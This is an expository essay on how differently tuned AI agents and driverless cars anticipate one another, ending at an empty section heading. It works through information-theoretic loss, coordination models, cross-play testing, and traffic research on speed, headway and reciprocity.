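Suppose driverless cars come with four equally common presets, which differ in how often the car yields at a junction. The invented numbers below show how well another driver can predict a car after learning its preset.

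| Preset | Chance of yielding | Remaining uncertainty | Correct guesses | Distance from the average car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 95% | 0.29 bit | 95% | 0.56 bit |
| Relaxed | 80% | 0.72 bit | 80% | 0.18 bit |
| Brisk | 40% | 0.97 bit | 60% | 0.08 bit |
| Bold | 10% | 0.47 bit | 90% | 0.69 bit |

Cars yield 56% of the time on average, so for a driver who doesn't know a car's preset, the entropy of its choice is 0.99 bit. Knowing the preset reduces the entropy to 0.61 bit on average, so a driver who doesn't know it loses about 0.38 bit of information. That driver's best guess is that the car will yield, which is right 56% of the time, while a driver who knows the preset can guess that Brisk and Bold cars will go ahead and be right 81% of the time.

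The last column gives each preset's Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its behavior departs from the average over all presets. The average of the column is the total loss, and Courteous and Bold account for more than four fifths of it. Strouse and colleagues also write their measure in this form, because it can then be estimated by averaging over many runs of the agent.

Removing Bold would cut the loss from 0.38 to 0.20 bit. Removing Brisk instead would raise it to 0.47 bit, because the remaining presets would be further apart on average. So offering fewer presets doesn't necessarily make agents easier to predict, and someone who wants to drop one should calculate the effect first.

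Now suppose the four presets yield 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. The loss is only about 0.02 bit. The driver's best guess is that the car will yield, whichever preset it has, so the driver is right 87.5% of the time with or without knowing the preset.

Even so, the difference can matter to a cautious driver. A driver who, as in the earlier game of chicken, needs the other car to be more than 90% likely to yield would stop for an average car in the second group but could safely go ahead of a Courteous one. The right action changes even though the number of correct guesses doesn't, so neither bits nor correct guesses can stand in for costs.

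### Estimating the loss from agents' behavior

To estimate the loss, a tester can run each preset many times in the same situations and count its actions. The result depends on which action the tester counts. A preset that adds emoji changes nearly every message, so the estimated loss would be large if *A* were the exact wording, but the preset may not change any bookings. *A* should therefore be the decision that counterparts need to anticipate.

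The context matters just as much. Suppose one preset always yields in the morning and never in the afternoon, while another does the reverse. Over a whole day, each yields half the time, so knowing the preset seems not to help predict whether the agent will yield. But within either the morning or the afternoon, the preset fully determines the action, and the loss is 1 bit. *C* should include only contexts the counterpart can see, or the estimate will describe a better-informed counterpart than the real one.

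Small samples exaggerate the loss, because chance differences between presets look like real ones. With 25 runs of each of four presets and a yes-or-no action, presets that made no difference would still show an average loss of about 0.02 bit, as much as the mild presets show in the second junction example. The tester can check for this by shuffling the preset labels among the runs and recalculating. *SynAct* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to small numbers of runs, though it relates an agent's actions to their outcomes instead of settings to actions. It leaves out any action with too few runs and scores a decision only if at least two actions remain.

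An agent's account of its own persona can't replace these counts. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of language models playing characters in simulated stories, compared each model's decisions with and without a persona, at 2,824 decision points per model. The models already did most of what the personas called for, so a character could act as described even if the description had changed nothing. Characters could also describe their personas accurately in interviews and still make the decisions the model would have made without them. How well a character represented its traits was almost unrelated to how much the persona changed its decisions, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09.

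Elsewhere, personas have had large effects. In the simulated stock trading of *THEATRON* (2026), a GPT model without a persona chose to hold in 90% of its decisions about Apple shares and 75% of its decisions about Tesla shares. Agents given personas meant to be overconfident chose to hold less often, by 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points. But sometimes the personas differed strongly from one another while each varied little in its own actions, which may mean that the persona fixed the action almost regardless of the market. An agent like that is easy to predict once its preset is known, but it may still serve its user badly.

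### From wrong predictions to costs

Economists have studied a similar problem in which people want to act on their own circumstances and also in step with others. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents each decide when their user should go to lunch, without consulting each other. Each user has an ideal time but would also like to arrive when the other does. For each of them, let

loss = (1 − *r*)(own action − own ideal)² + *r*(own action − other's action)²

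where *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on arriving together. Because of the squares, being 20 minutes out is four times as bad as being 10 minutes out. The users' ideals are private and independent of each other, with an average of 12:30 and a variance of *v*, meaning that the squared distance from 12:30 averages *v*.

Suppose every agent moves a fraction *k* of the way from 12:30 to its user's ideal. The squared distance between the user's arrival and ideal then averages (1 − *k*)²*v*. Two independent ideals have an average squared difference of 2*v*, so the squared gap between the two arrivals averages 2*k*²*v*. Putting these into the formula gives an expected loss of

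*v*[(1 − *r*)(1 − *k*)² + 2*rk*²]

Different rules about tuning lead to different values of *k*.

- **One fixed average setting.** Everyone goes at 12:30, so *k* = 0 and the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*v*.
- **Outright tuning.** Each agent follows its user's ideal exactly, so *k* = 1 and the loss is 2*rv*.
- **Tuning discounted in the user's own interest.** Ana's agent expects Ben's to aim for 12:30 on average, and it cannot affect how widely Ben's choices vary. Setting the derivative of its expected loss to zero gives (1 − *r*)(action − ideal) + *r*(action − average) = 0. Its best action is therefore (1 − *r*) × ideal + *r* × average, which means *k* = 1 − *r*. When both agents do this, the loss is *r*(1 − *r*)(2 − *r*)*v*.
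- **The joint optimum.** Minimizing the expected loss of both users over *k* gives (1 − *r*)(1 − *k*) = 2*rk*, so *k* = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). The loss is 2*r*(1 − *r*)*v*/(1 + *r*).

The table gives each user's expected loss as a multiple of *v*. The second column shows what time the agent would send a user whose ideal time is 13:00 if *r* = 0.5.

| Rule | Lunch time at *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 1/3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
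|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average | 12:30 | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Outright tuning | 13:00 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.800 |
| Discounted in own interest | 12:45 | 0.171 | 0.370 | 0.375 | 0.099 |
| Joint optimum | 12:40 | 0.164 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.095 |

Full tuning does worse than the fixed setting when 2*r* is greater than 1 − *r*, which is whenever *r* exceeds one third. At that threshold, users care half as much about matching each other as about their own ideals, and the two options do equally well on average. Both do worse than partial tuning, which beats the fixed setting at every *r* between 0 and 1, even when each agent considers only its own user's interests.

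Users who each choose for themselves keep more tuning than is jointly best, because 1 − *r* is always larger than (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). When Ana's agent moves toward her ideal, it counts her loss from the wider gap but ignores Ben's equal loss. At *r* = 0.5, it goes half of the way when it should go a third. The harm from this is modest: switching from outright tuning to self-interested discounting cuts the loss by 62.5%, and moving from there to the joint optimum cuts the remaining loss by only 11%. In this model, an agent that follows its user's preferences to the letter causes far more loss than a selfish one that allows for what others are likely to do.

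*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses the same pair of squared losses for a company with two divisions, each of which wants to suit its local market and match the other. The weights on the managers' own ideals are the self-interested ones above if each manager cares only about their own division, and the jointly best ones if each weighs both divisions' profits equally. This suggests having each agent count its counterpart's losses as heavily as its own user's, as an alternative to capping users' choices.

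Disclosure also helps here. If both agents know both ideals, each agent's self-interested best action is (own ideal + *r* × other's ideal)/(1 + *r*). At *r* = 0.5, the expected loss falls from 0.375*v* to 0.222*v*, well below the lowest they could reach by cooperating with their ideals hidden. This assumes that both report their ideals honestly, but Alonso and colleagues show that each side has a reason to exaggerate.

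The formula's weights, *r* and 1 − *r*, come from *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002). In that model, a large population shares one ideal that nobody knows exactly. Matching others is zero-sum, so it is worth nothing to society as a whole, and people rely *too much* on information that everyone shares. Morris and Shin concluded that better public information can do harm, though Svensson replied in *The Social Value of Public Information* that in their model this happens only in very special circumstances. Ana and Ben, by contrast, both lose when they miss each other at lunch, so they rely too little on the shared average. Anyone who uses such a model to justify a limit should first check that coordination in the task creates value rather than moving it from one party to another.

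All four losses grow in proportion to *v*, without the sudden collapse seen in the calendar-and-chat convention, because agents here can compromise by going a little earlier or later instead of having to pick either the calendar or the chat. The model would be a bad guide to a choice with no middle option. Squared losses also understate outcomes such as a crash, where harm jumps at a particular point.

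### Letting the presets meet

The most direct way to find the cost is to let differently tuned agents deal with each other. Researchers do this with agents that have trained separately and must cooperate at their first meeting, a problem called zero-shot coordination. They compare self-play, in which an agent meets a copy of itself, with cross-play, in which it meets a different agent. For presets, the procedure is as follows:

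1. Choose a task in which the parties have to anticipate each other, and decide how to score it.
2. Pair every preset with itself and with every other, many times and in both roles if the roles differ. Four presets make 10 pairings, and ChatGPT's seven personalities would make 28.
3. Enter the average scores in a cross-play matrix, with a row and a column for each preset. The diagonal then contains the self-play scores.
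4. Subtract the average of the other cells from the average of the diagonal. A large positive gap means that agents do well only with others of their own kind.
5. Look for single cells that are much lower than the diagonal cells of the two presets involved.

In research on cooperation, both agents usually receive the same score. Tuned agents serve different users, so a tester should keep a score for each side and another for any bystanders. An unyielding preset may look excellent if the matrix records only what its own user gets.

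An average can mislead in other ways. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a sample of only a few pairings may miss some clusters. In one group of eight agents, three were noticeably weaker than the rest. When every agent plays every other, a few weak agents are in a large share of the pairings and can make the whole group look incompatible.

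In their main experiment, Wolski and colleagues trained agents for a cooperative game using 11 versions of the same learning method that differed in details of the code. Pairs of agents from the same version scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85, so the details made no meaningful difference. A test of presets also needs to compare pairs from the same preset with pairs from different presets. If separate runs of one preset coordinate badly, a low score between two presets is weak evidence that the settings are responsible.

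### Reading incompatible presets off the matrix

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, give exact conditions for two strategies to be compatible. Write J(*i*,*j*) for the average score when strategy *i* meets strategy *j*. Strategies that share a convention must satisfy

J(*i*,*j*) ≥ min[J(*i*,*i*), J(*j*,*j*)] − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, the pair must do nearly as well as the weaker of the two does with its own copy. Two conventions are incompatible if every pair that mixes them scores at least δ below that weaker self-play score, where δ is larger than ε.

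Suppose three presets propose meeting changes in the calendar 95%, 90% and 10% of the time, and otherwise in the group chat. They match copies of themselves 90.5%, 82% and 82% of the time, respectively. The first two match each other 86% of the time, but the third matches them only 14% and 18% of the time. With ε at 5 percentage points and δ at 30, the first two share a convention, and the third is incompatible with both. Self-play scores alone would not reveal this incompatibility, because the second and third presets have the same score.

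Such groups are hard to spot by eye when there are many presets. In a longer version of their paper, Sriraman and colleagues treat each row of the matrix as a profile of how well a strategy works with each of the others. They then group strategies with similar profiles, though the analyst has to decide how many groups to look for. They warn that one of their two grouping methods assumes that any two agents with the same convention are compatible. This assumption is false when the agents must take different roles and have no way to tell who takes which.

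The junction is a task of that kind. A meeting there goes well if exactly one car yields. If each car decides independently, the four presets from the first example succeed this often:

| | Courteous | Relaxed | Brisk | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Courteous** | 10% | 23% | 59% | 86% |
| **Relaxed** | 23% | 32% | 56% | 74% |
| **Brisk** | 59% | 56% | 48% | 42% |
| **Bold** | 86% | 74% | 42% | 18% |

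Here cross-play averages 57% and self-play only 27%. Every pair passes the compatibility test, even Courteous with Relaxed, because two Courteous cars do even worse. Self-play is the wrong baseline for this task. Sriraman and colleagues' coordination efficiency is a better measure. It divides a pair's score by the best score any car could achieve with the same partner. A car that always went ahead would succeed with a Courteous partner 95% of the time. Relative to that best score, Bold achieves 91% and Relaxed only 24%.

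The table also doesn't distinguish between two cars that wait for each other and two that crash. Two Bold cars succeed more often than two Courteous ones, but both Bold cars go ahead in 81% of their meetings, compared with 0.25% for the Courteous pair. A tester should therefore count severe failures separately. Even then, a test can miss rare failures. If a pair of presets causes a disaster once in 10,000 meetings, a tester needs about 30,000 meetings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

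The information measure also misses rare dangers. Suppose 999 cars in 1,000 always yield at a certain crossing and one never does. The loss is about 0.01 bit, half the loss from the four harmless-looking presets in the second junction example. But a driver who relies on the usual behavior will be wrong every time that one car appears. An average over all users hides this, so it helps to report each preset's distance from average behavior, as in the table of four, and to ask what happens to someone who meets the most unusual one.

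A single score for each pair also doesn't show how the agents adapt. In the first junction example, a driver who has met the same car once before and expects it to repeat what it did is right 73% of the time, compared with 56% for a stranger and 81% for someone who knows the preset. In one of Sriraman and colleagues' tasks, agents had to pick matching actions over 20 rounds. The agent they designed tested its partner for three to six rounds before settling on a convention, while most others settled within three. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, the longer testing reduced the agent's reward by up to 5% with partners that could follow only one convention, but increased it by 10 to 50% with partners that could switch.

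Adaptability can cause failures of its own. In a simulated manufacturing task, many of the rival agents did very badly with adaptable partners because agent and partner each waited for the other to commit. Recording the scores round by round would reveal such deadlocks. It would also separate the harm to a regular counterpart from that to a bystander, who may interact with the agent only in the first round.

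### Locating a convention and pricing it

A low cell in the matrix shows that two presets fail when paired, but not why. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) tackled this problem in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, using the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about a card's color or number so that the team can play cards in the right order. Much of their success depends on conventions about what a hint implies beyond its literal content.

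For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail if the player had used only the literal information. They call the difference between this predicted failure rate and the actual one the convention gap. It was 26 percentage points for human players. For AI agents, it ranged from 1.6 points for those trained to take hints literally to 21.7 points for those that had learned to read much more into them.

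Breaking the gap down by situation shows which conventions the players used. The AI agents with the largest gap often played a card immediately after a color hint about it. Based only on the literal information, 41% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did, because the agents treated a color hint as a sign that the card was playable. These plays accounted for three quarters of their gap. The human players, from a community that teaches its conventions, also used a hint about one card to tell a partner to play a different one. In the clearest cases, 6% of such plays failed, although the literal information implied that 70% would. The AI agents hardly ever used hints this way.

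Fukushima and Puphal measured how much a convention contributed to the AI agents' score by preventing them from playing in selected situations and recording how far the score fell. Any interruption disturbs a game, so they also blocked equally frequent plays at random. Blocking the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, from a normal score of about 24. Blocking random plays just as often lowered it by 0.27, so at most about 0.12 points came from losing the convention itself, and that difference could have been due to chance. A test of presets could use the same control by adding a version of the default agent that randomly departs from its usual choices as often as the tuned agent does.

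Blocking the eight largest situations one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. The difference arose because the agents had been finding ways around each single block. When they could not play a card immediately after a color hint, for example, they often played it a turn later. They lost 2 points that way, but nearly 6 when they were banned from playing such cards at all. These agents could not retrain, and agents with time to learn new conventions might lose less.

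The same thing could happen with tuning. If one setting makes Ana's agent ignore who asked for a room first, her agent and Ben's may still resolve a clash by messaging each other. If another setting stops her agent from negotiating without her approval, they may still give the room to whoever asked first. Each setting would look almost harmless if tested alone, but a user who chose both would leave the agents with no way to resolve the clash.

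Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten settings with three options each make 59,049 different agents and about 1.7 billion pairings. The information measure can help choose which combinations to test, since it requires running each agent only in fixed situations rather than against every other agent. But in Hanabi, a situation's contribution to the gap did not predict how much blocking it would hurt performance, and ranking settings by bits could be misleading for the same reason. A sensible sample would include the combinations that users choose most often and those in which several settings disable different ways of coordinating.

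## Which differences between drivers disturb traffic

Drivers have to anticipate strangers many times a minute, at speeds where a wrong guess can kill someone. They also have different aims, such as getting to work quickly or finding a parking space. Researchers have recorded speeds, gaps and crashes for decades, so traffic offers unusually good evidence on which differences between parties do harm.

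The comparison with other AI agents has limits. A crash hurts both drivers, which gives each a strong reason to accommodate the other, whereas Ana's agent loses little if it doesn't accommodate Ben's. A driver can do only a few things, mainly speed up, slow down, steer and signal, while an agent can write anything. The law settles much of what drivers might otherwise dispute, and police enforce it. A driver behind a slow car also learns its speed within seconds, but Ben can't see how readily Ana's agent yields. A difference that drivers cope with easily could therefore cause trouble among office agents.

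The law sets which side of the road people drive on, whatever their own preference. Sweden switched from left to right in September 1967. Road deaths fell from about 1,300 in 1966 to about 1,100 in 1967, and were back near 1,300 by 1969. Drivers were probably more careful while the rule was new, and the government had lowered speed limits and run a long publicity campaign. Only four months of 1967 came after the switch, so yearly totals are a rough measure of its effect. Still, they suggest that people can safely replace even a vital convention if everyone changes together and knows that everyone else is changing.

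### Target speed and politeness in a simulated fleet

Most differences between drivers are less clear-cut than which side of the road they drive on. In *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, Le Maitre and Prorok (2020) simulated automated cars with different controllers sharing a highway. Each car used one model to follow the car ahead and another to change lanes.

The car-following model is a refinement of this formula:

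acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *d* the gap it aims for. Le Maitre and Prorok varied the exponent between 3 and 5. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches its target speed. As the gap shrinks toward *d*, the last term grows and the car accelerates less or brakes.

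The gap *d* is the sum of a minimum distance, the distance the car covers in a chosen headway time, and an extra margin if it is closing in on the car ahead. At 30 meters per second, or about 67 mph, a driver with a minimum distance of 4 meters and a headway time of 2 seconds aims for a gap of 64 meters.

The lane-change model has a setting that looks much more like a user's values. A car moves over if this won't force the car behind it in the new lane to brake too hard, and if

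own gain + *p* × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

The gains are changes in acceleration, and *p* is politeness. Suppose a car would gain 0.6 by changing lanes, its new follower would lose 0.8, its old follower would gain 0.1, and the threshold is 0.2. At *p* = 0 the total is just the car's own gain of 0.6, which is above the threshold, so it moves. At *p* = 1 the total is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so it stays. The version in the simulation also had a bias toward the slower lane.

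To create a varied fleet, Le Maitre and Prorok drew each car's settings at random from bell curves around the fleet's averages, within realistic limits. They then widened the curves until the standard deviation of each setting was a fifth of its permitted range. Target speeds could range from 40 to 100 mph, so their standard deviation reached 12 mph, while politeness could range from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation reached 0.2. The cars drove for two simulated minutes on a cloverleaf junction with merges, exits and long stretches of highway.

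Greater variety reduced the maximum throughput by over 10% in all cases and by over 15% in many. Cars also changed lanes more often, and they accelerated and braked harder.

Le Maitre and Prorok then used Sobol analysis, which divides the variation in an outcome among the inputs that produced it. Across 36,000 combinations, the spread of target speeds accounted for about 95% of the variation in throughput, in lane changes and in acceleration. They could not distinguish the effect of any other setting from zero, even when they held the spread of target speeds fixed. Neither varying politeness nor raising the fleet's average politeness made a significant difference.

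Target speed matters because a fast car that catches up with a slow one has to brake or change lanes, and either move can force the cars behind to adjust. The simulation is weaker evidence that differences in politeness are harmless. The simulated cars reacted to what other cars were doing without predicting what they would do next, so an unusually rude car could not prove a prediction wrong. The tests also left out negative politeness, which the lane-change model allows for drivers who gain from holding others up. Because the car-following model is designed to be essentially free of crashes, the simulation could show only indirect signs of danger.

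It also could not show the effect of different headway times, because every car had the same one, 2.0 seconds.

### How much it matters that drivers keep different gaps

Headway time strongly affects how many cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 meters long, keep a minimum distance of 4 meters and travel at 30 meters per second, one passes a given point every *T* + 0.3 seconds, where *T* is the headway time. A lane carries about 1,570 cars an hour if *T* is 2 seconds and about 2,770 if it is 1 second. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) reports that longer time gaps also reduce capacity for simulated cars with learned controllers.

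That is the effect of the average gap. Korbmacher and Tordeux (2026), in *Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow*, examined the effect of variety and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the one for target speed. They modeled cars on a single-lane loop and asked when a small disturbance would die out instead of growing into a stop-and-go wave. In the simplest version of their model, it dies out if

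(average time gap)² + variance of the time gaps ≥ threshold

The loop's throughput depends only on the average gap, so giving drivers different gaps with the same average makes traffic more stable without reducing throughput. In the best arrangement, one car keeps a very long gap as a buffer while all the others keep the shortest gap allowed.

With 20 cars and a threshold of 2.25, identical cars need gaps of 1.5 seconds. If 19 of them shorten their gaps to 0.8 seconds, the buffer car needs a gap of √(20 × 2.25 − 19 × 0.64), or about 5.7 seconds. The average gap falls to 1.05 seconds, and the loop carries 43% more traffic.

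On a real highway, other drivers would probably move into a gap that long. Users also have little reason to volunteer as the buffer car, so someone would have to choose it. That makes the arrangement closer to a convention with assigned roles than to users tuning their cars freely. The condition also covers only the longest waves, and Korbmacher and Tordeux note that shorter ones can become unstable when cars differ.

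Differences in how strongly cars react to their gaps make traffic less stable in the same simple version of the model. *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024) shows that if some drivers have a constant tendency to accelerate more than others, this alone can start stop-and-go waves in nonlinear models, but not in linear ones, which are less realistic.

Experiments with real drivers don't settle which differences disturb traffic. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 25 people driving in a line in Hefei, China. Small changes in speed faded as they passed back along the line. In a simulated line of cars with identical cruise control, calibrated to commercial systems, similar changes grew into six stop-and-go waves. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fading to the way people vary their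 distance from the car ahead, especially as their speed changes.

But the comparison replaces varied drivers with identical ones and also replaces people with one type of controller, so either change could explain the waves. Identical cars with a better controller might have done as well as the people did. Human drivers also produced stop-and-go waves in earlier experiments on circular tracks.

Whether automated cars increase or reduce traffic flow can depend on how fast traffic is moving. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted a car-following model to recorded trips by human-driven and automated cars and simulated mixtures of the two. At 10 meters per second, the automated cars kept longer time gaps than people did, so adding more of them reduced the flow. At 20 and 30 meters per second, they kept shorter gaps, so adding more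 increased it. Some of this difference may come from where the automated cars were recorded, since much of the high-speed data came from highways.

The order of the cars also mattered. Disturbances generally grew most when there were many automated cars and they drove in clusters. In the worst 5% of simulated lines, a disturbance at 10 meters per second could grow to about 3.5 times its original size by the end of the line, compared with 1.4 times at 20 meters per second. A regulator who tested the same mixture of cars only at highway speed would miss most of this growth.

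These simulations had a single lane and no overtaking, so they don't contradict Le Maitre and Prorok's result on target speed. They do show that headway time should be tested separately, and that reducing variety isn't always the right goal.

### Whether it is dangerous to drive at a different speed

Researchers have disagreed for 60 years about whether crash records show that differences in speed are dangerous as well as inefficient. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) reviews the early work. In 1964, David Solomon studied crashes involving 10,000 drivers on rural American highways. Crash rates were lowest for drivers near the average speed of traffic and rose for both slower and faster drivers, forming a U-shaped curve. In 1968, Cirillo found a similar curve for interstate highways in a study limited to crashes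 between vehicles travelling in the same direction.

Charles Lave argued in 1985 that differences in speed between drivers are what make traffic dangerous. He had found that fatality rates were strongly related to the variance of speeds but had no discernible relationship to the average speed. "Variance kills, not speed," he wrote, in a passage that the advocacy site SENSE (1998) quotes in its material on photo radar. Lave wanted the authorities to act against slow drivers as well as fast ones.

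Overtaking is a plausible mechanism. Hauer showed in 1971 that drivers take part in the fewest overtakings at the median speed. Suppose each kilometer of road has one car going 90 km/h, one going 100 and one going 110, all in the same direction. A driver going 100 overtakes or is overtaken 20 times an hour. For a driver going 70 or 130, this happens 90 times an hour.

The slow side of Solomon's curve has not held up well, though. He relied on estimates by police, drivers and other people for the speeds of the crashed cars, and many of the slow cars were probably turning or had just joined the road. The Research Triangle Institute later studied 114 crashes in Indiana, using pavement sensors and trained investigators. Turning vehicles accounted for 44% of the crashes. When those were excluded, risk hardly varied within 15 mph of the average speed, but cars going much faster or slower still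 had about six times the average risk.

Australian studies in the 1990s found no extra risk for slow drivers. One, by Kloeden and colleagues, compared more than 150 cars in injury crashes with other cars at the same places and times of day. Risk was lowest near or below the median speed and rose exponentially above it. The type of crash also counts against Lave's explanation. Trouble with overtaking would mostly lead to crashes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, but these made up fewer than a third of American crashes in 1996 and only 5% of fatal ones.

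For purely statistical reasons, a road with more varied speeds can also have more crashes even if no driver is affected by anyone else's speed. Suppose a driver's risk is 1 at 100 km/h and doubles with every extra 10 km/h. If everyone drives at 100, the average risk is 1. If half drive at 90 and half at 110, it is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. The average speed is the same, but crashes are 25% more common, only because the fast drivers add more risk than the slow ones remove. Making the slow drivers speed up to 100 would double their risk.

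Newer work hasn't resolved this. *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes* (2006) reviews earlier studies, most of which looked at absolute speed and found that crash rates rise steeply with it. But the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Speed Crash Modification Factors (CMFs) Using SHRP2 Roadway Information Database* (2024), which covers roads in Washington and North Carolina, identifies variation in speed as the most important speed measure on rural highways and freeways. More variation usually went with more crashes. These are associations between roads, so part of the effect could arise as in the example above.

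Differences in speed probably cause some crashes where cars overtake often, but the evidence doesn't show how many. A limit on very high speeds makes sense whether the danger comes from speed itself or from differences in speed, but a minimum speed makes sense only if the differences are dangerous. Similarly, disclosing an agent's extreme setting helps only if the harm comes from others not expecting it.

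### Customs about who goes first

Local customs fill some of the gaps in traffic law. In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, oncoming drivers often let a car that is waiting to turn left go first. An oncoming car that followed only the written law would drive straight on, and a driver who expected the "Pittsburgh left" might turn into its path. Flashing headlights can also confuse visitors, since they mean "go ahead" in some places and "I'm coming through" in others. Whether an automated car follows such customs is therefore a setting that other drivers rely on, but the simulated fleets had no such setting.

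*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested how driver assistance affects one such custom, taking turns to give way. In 150 pairs, people recruited online drove small robot cars by remote control toward each other on a single-lane road for 10 rounds. Each driver could earn up to $1.50 per round by reaching the far end quickly, and got nothing after 30 seconds. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but doing so cut the speed of the driver's own car by 75%.

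This is a game of chicken, like the one at the one-lane bridge. In the table, *b* is the reward for driving straight through, *c* is the loss from swerving, and *k* is the loss when automatic steering swerves for the driver.

| Your choice | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight, no automatic steering** | 0 (crash) | *b* |
| **Go straight, automatic steering** | *b* − *k* | *b* |
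| **Swerve** | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Two drivers who take turns average *b* − *c*/2 each, which is more than a driver gets by always swerving. Automatic steering removes the risk of a head-on crash. If *k* is no larger than *c*, going straight is then at least as good as swerving whatever the other driver does, so drivers no longer need to predict each other.

Both people in a pair had the same type of assistance and knew it. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs took turns giving way.

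| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None (manual driving) | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking stopped the car once and left the driver to decide what to do next, which gave people time to coordinate. With automatic steering, people drove faster, and in at least 96% of cases they had not swerved before the collision warning. They also sent fewer messages, and the cars often passed each other before a message could arrive.

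The pairs with both systems show that the payoffs can't be the whole explanation. For them, pressing on meant stopping, then creeping forward and swerving at reduced speed, which gave a lower payoff than giving way. Taking turns again gave the highest payoff, but few pairs did it. Shirado and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the drivers may no longer have seen avoiding a crash as a problem they had to solve together.

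Among pairs with messages, people with automatic steering earned 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents in manual driving. They earned even more than the pairs who successfully took turns, so they no longer needed that custom to earn well. A further 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. In the second half, they gave way hardly more often than if the system had stayed on, though they might have recovered the custom with more than five rounds.

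A later experiment, which Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, ran with 240 people in 120 pairs, compared robot cars with virtual ones. Without automatic steering, pairs took turns in these shares of rounds:

| Cars | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Real | 4.7% | 24.7% |

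With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any of the four conditions. The results with virtual cars are the more useful confirmation, because the setup with real cars was close to the earlier one.

Neither experiment tested values that users had tuned. The researchers chose the assistance, and both cars in a pair always had the same kind, so no driver met another whose setting was different or hidden. The experiments show only that a feature which protects its user from the consequences of a clash can weaken the user's reason to anticipate others. For example, if a company kept a spare room for every booking clash, Ana and Ben might stop following first come, first served, and then be without that rule on a day when the rooms ran out.

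Taking turns also depends on the same drivers meeting again. Cortés-Berrueco, Gershenson and Stephens (2016), in *Traffic Games*, left this kind of reciprocity out of their freeway model because two drivers rarely meet twice. Automated cars can still cooperate. *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems* describes simulated cars that each learned from their own rewards and came to cooperate, although nothing rewarded them for improving traffic as a whole.

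An online survey comes closer to measuring the effect of tuning. In *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles*, Zhang, Ling and Awad (2023) asked people what they would do near vehicles that drove aggressively or conservatively. The vehicles' style affected the answers differently depending on whether the situation resembled a game of chicken or a public goods game, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute. People may act differently on the road than they said they would in the survey.

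### Finding the settings that others rely on

Commercial automated cars already differ in how they drive, according to *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025), and their makers often keep controller details secret. The traffic research gives regulators little reason to make all these cars drive alike. It identifies a few settings that affect other drivers, such as target speed and headway time, and some variety in headway time may even help.

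Driving-style presets can affect speed too. In *PersonaDrive* (2026), a simulated car's average speed rose by 19.8% and its acceleration by 24.9% when its driving style changed from conservative to aggressive. On one route, the aggressive version overtook a cyclist right away, while the conservative one waited behind.

A limit can also leave users some choice. Korbmacher and Tordeux note that ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, doesn't let drivers select a time gap below 0.8 seconds. Drivers who want more distance can choose a longer gap, and the standard requires at least one option between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds for higher speeds.

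A company could look for the important settings of its office agents much as Le Maitre and Prorok did for cars. It would vary tone, priorities, readiness to yield and the need for approval all at once, count the clashes, and work out how much each setting contributes to them. It would then hold the most important setting fixed and repeat the test, in case that setting had hidden the effects of others. The test should include agents that try to predict each other, which the simulated cars did not do.

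If readiness to yield explained nearly all the clashes, the company could limit or disclose that setting and leave the others to users. Le Maitre and Prorok likewise propose that carmakers could agree on similar target speeds and keep the other details of their controllers confidential.

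## Who should choose the values of a driverless car

Carmakers could agree on similar target speeds without settling any moral question. It is harder to decide what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid a crash and can only affect who gets hurt. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for over a decade about whether the user, the maker or the state should decide that, and theirs is the most developed debate about letting users choose a machine's values. The crash settings they discuss are still hypothetical, but drivers can already choose how aggressively some cars drive.

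### Approving of one car and buying another

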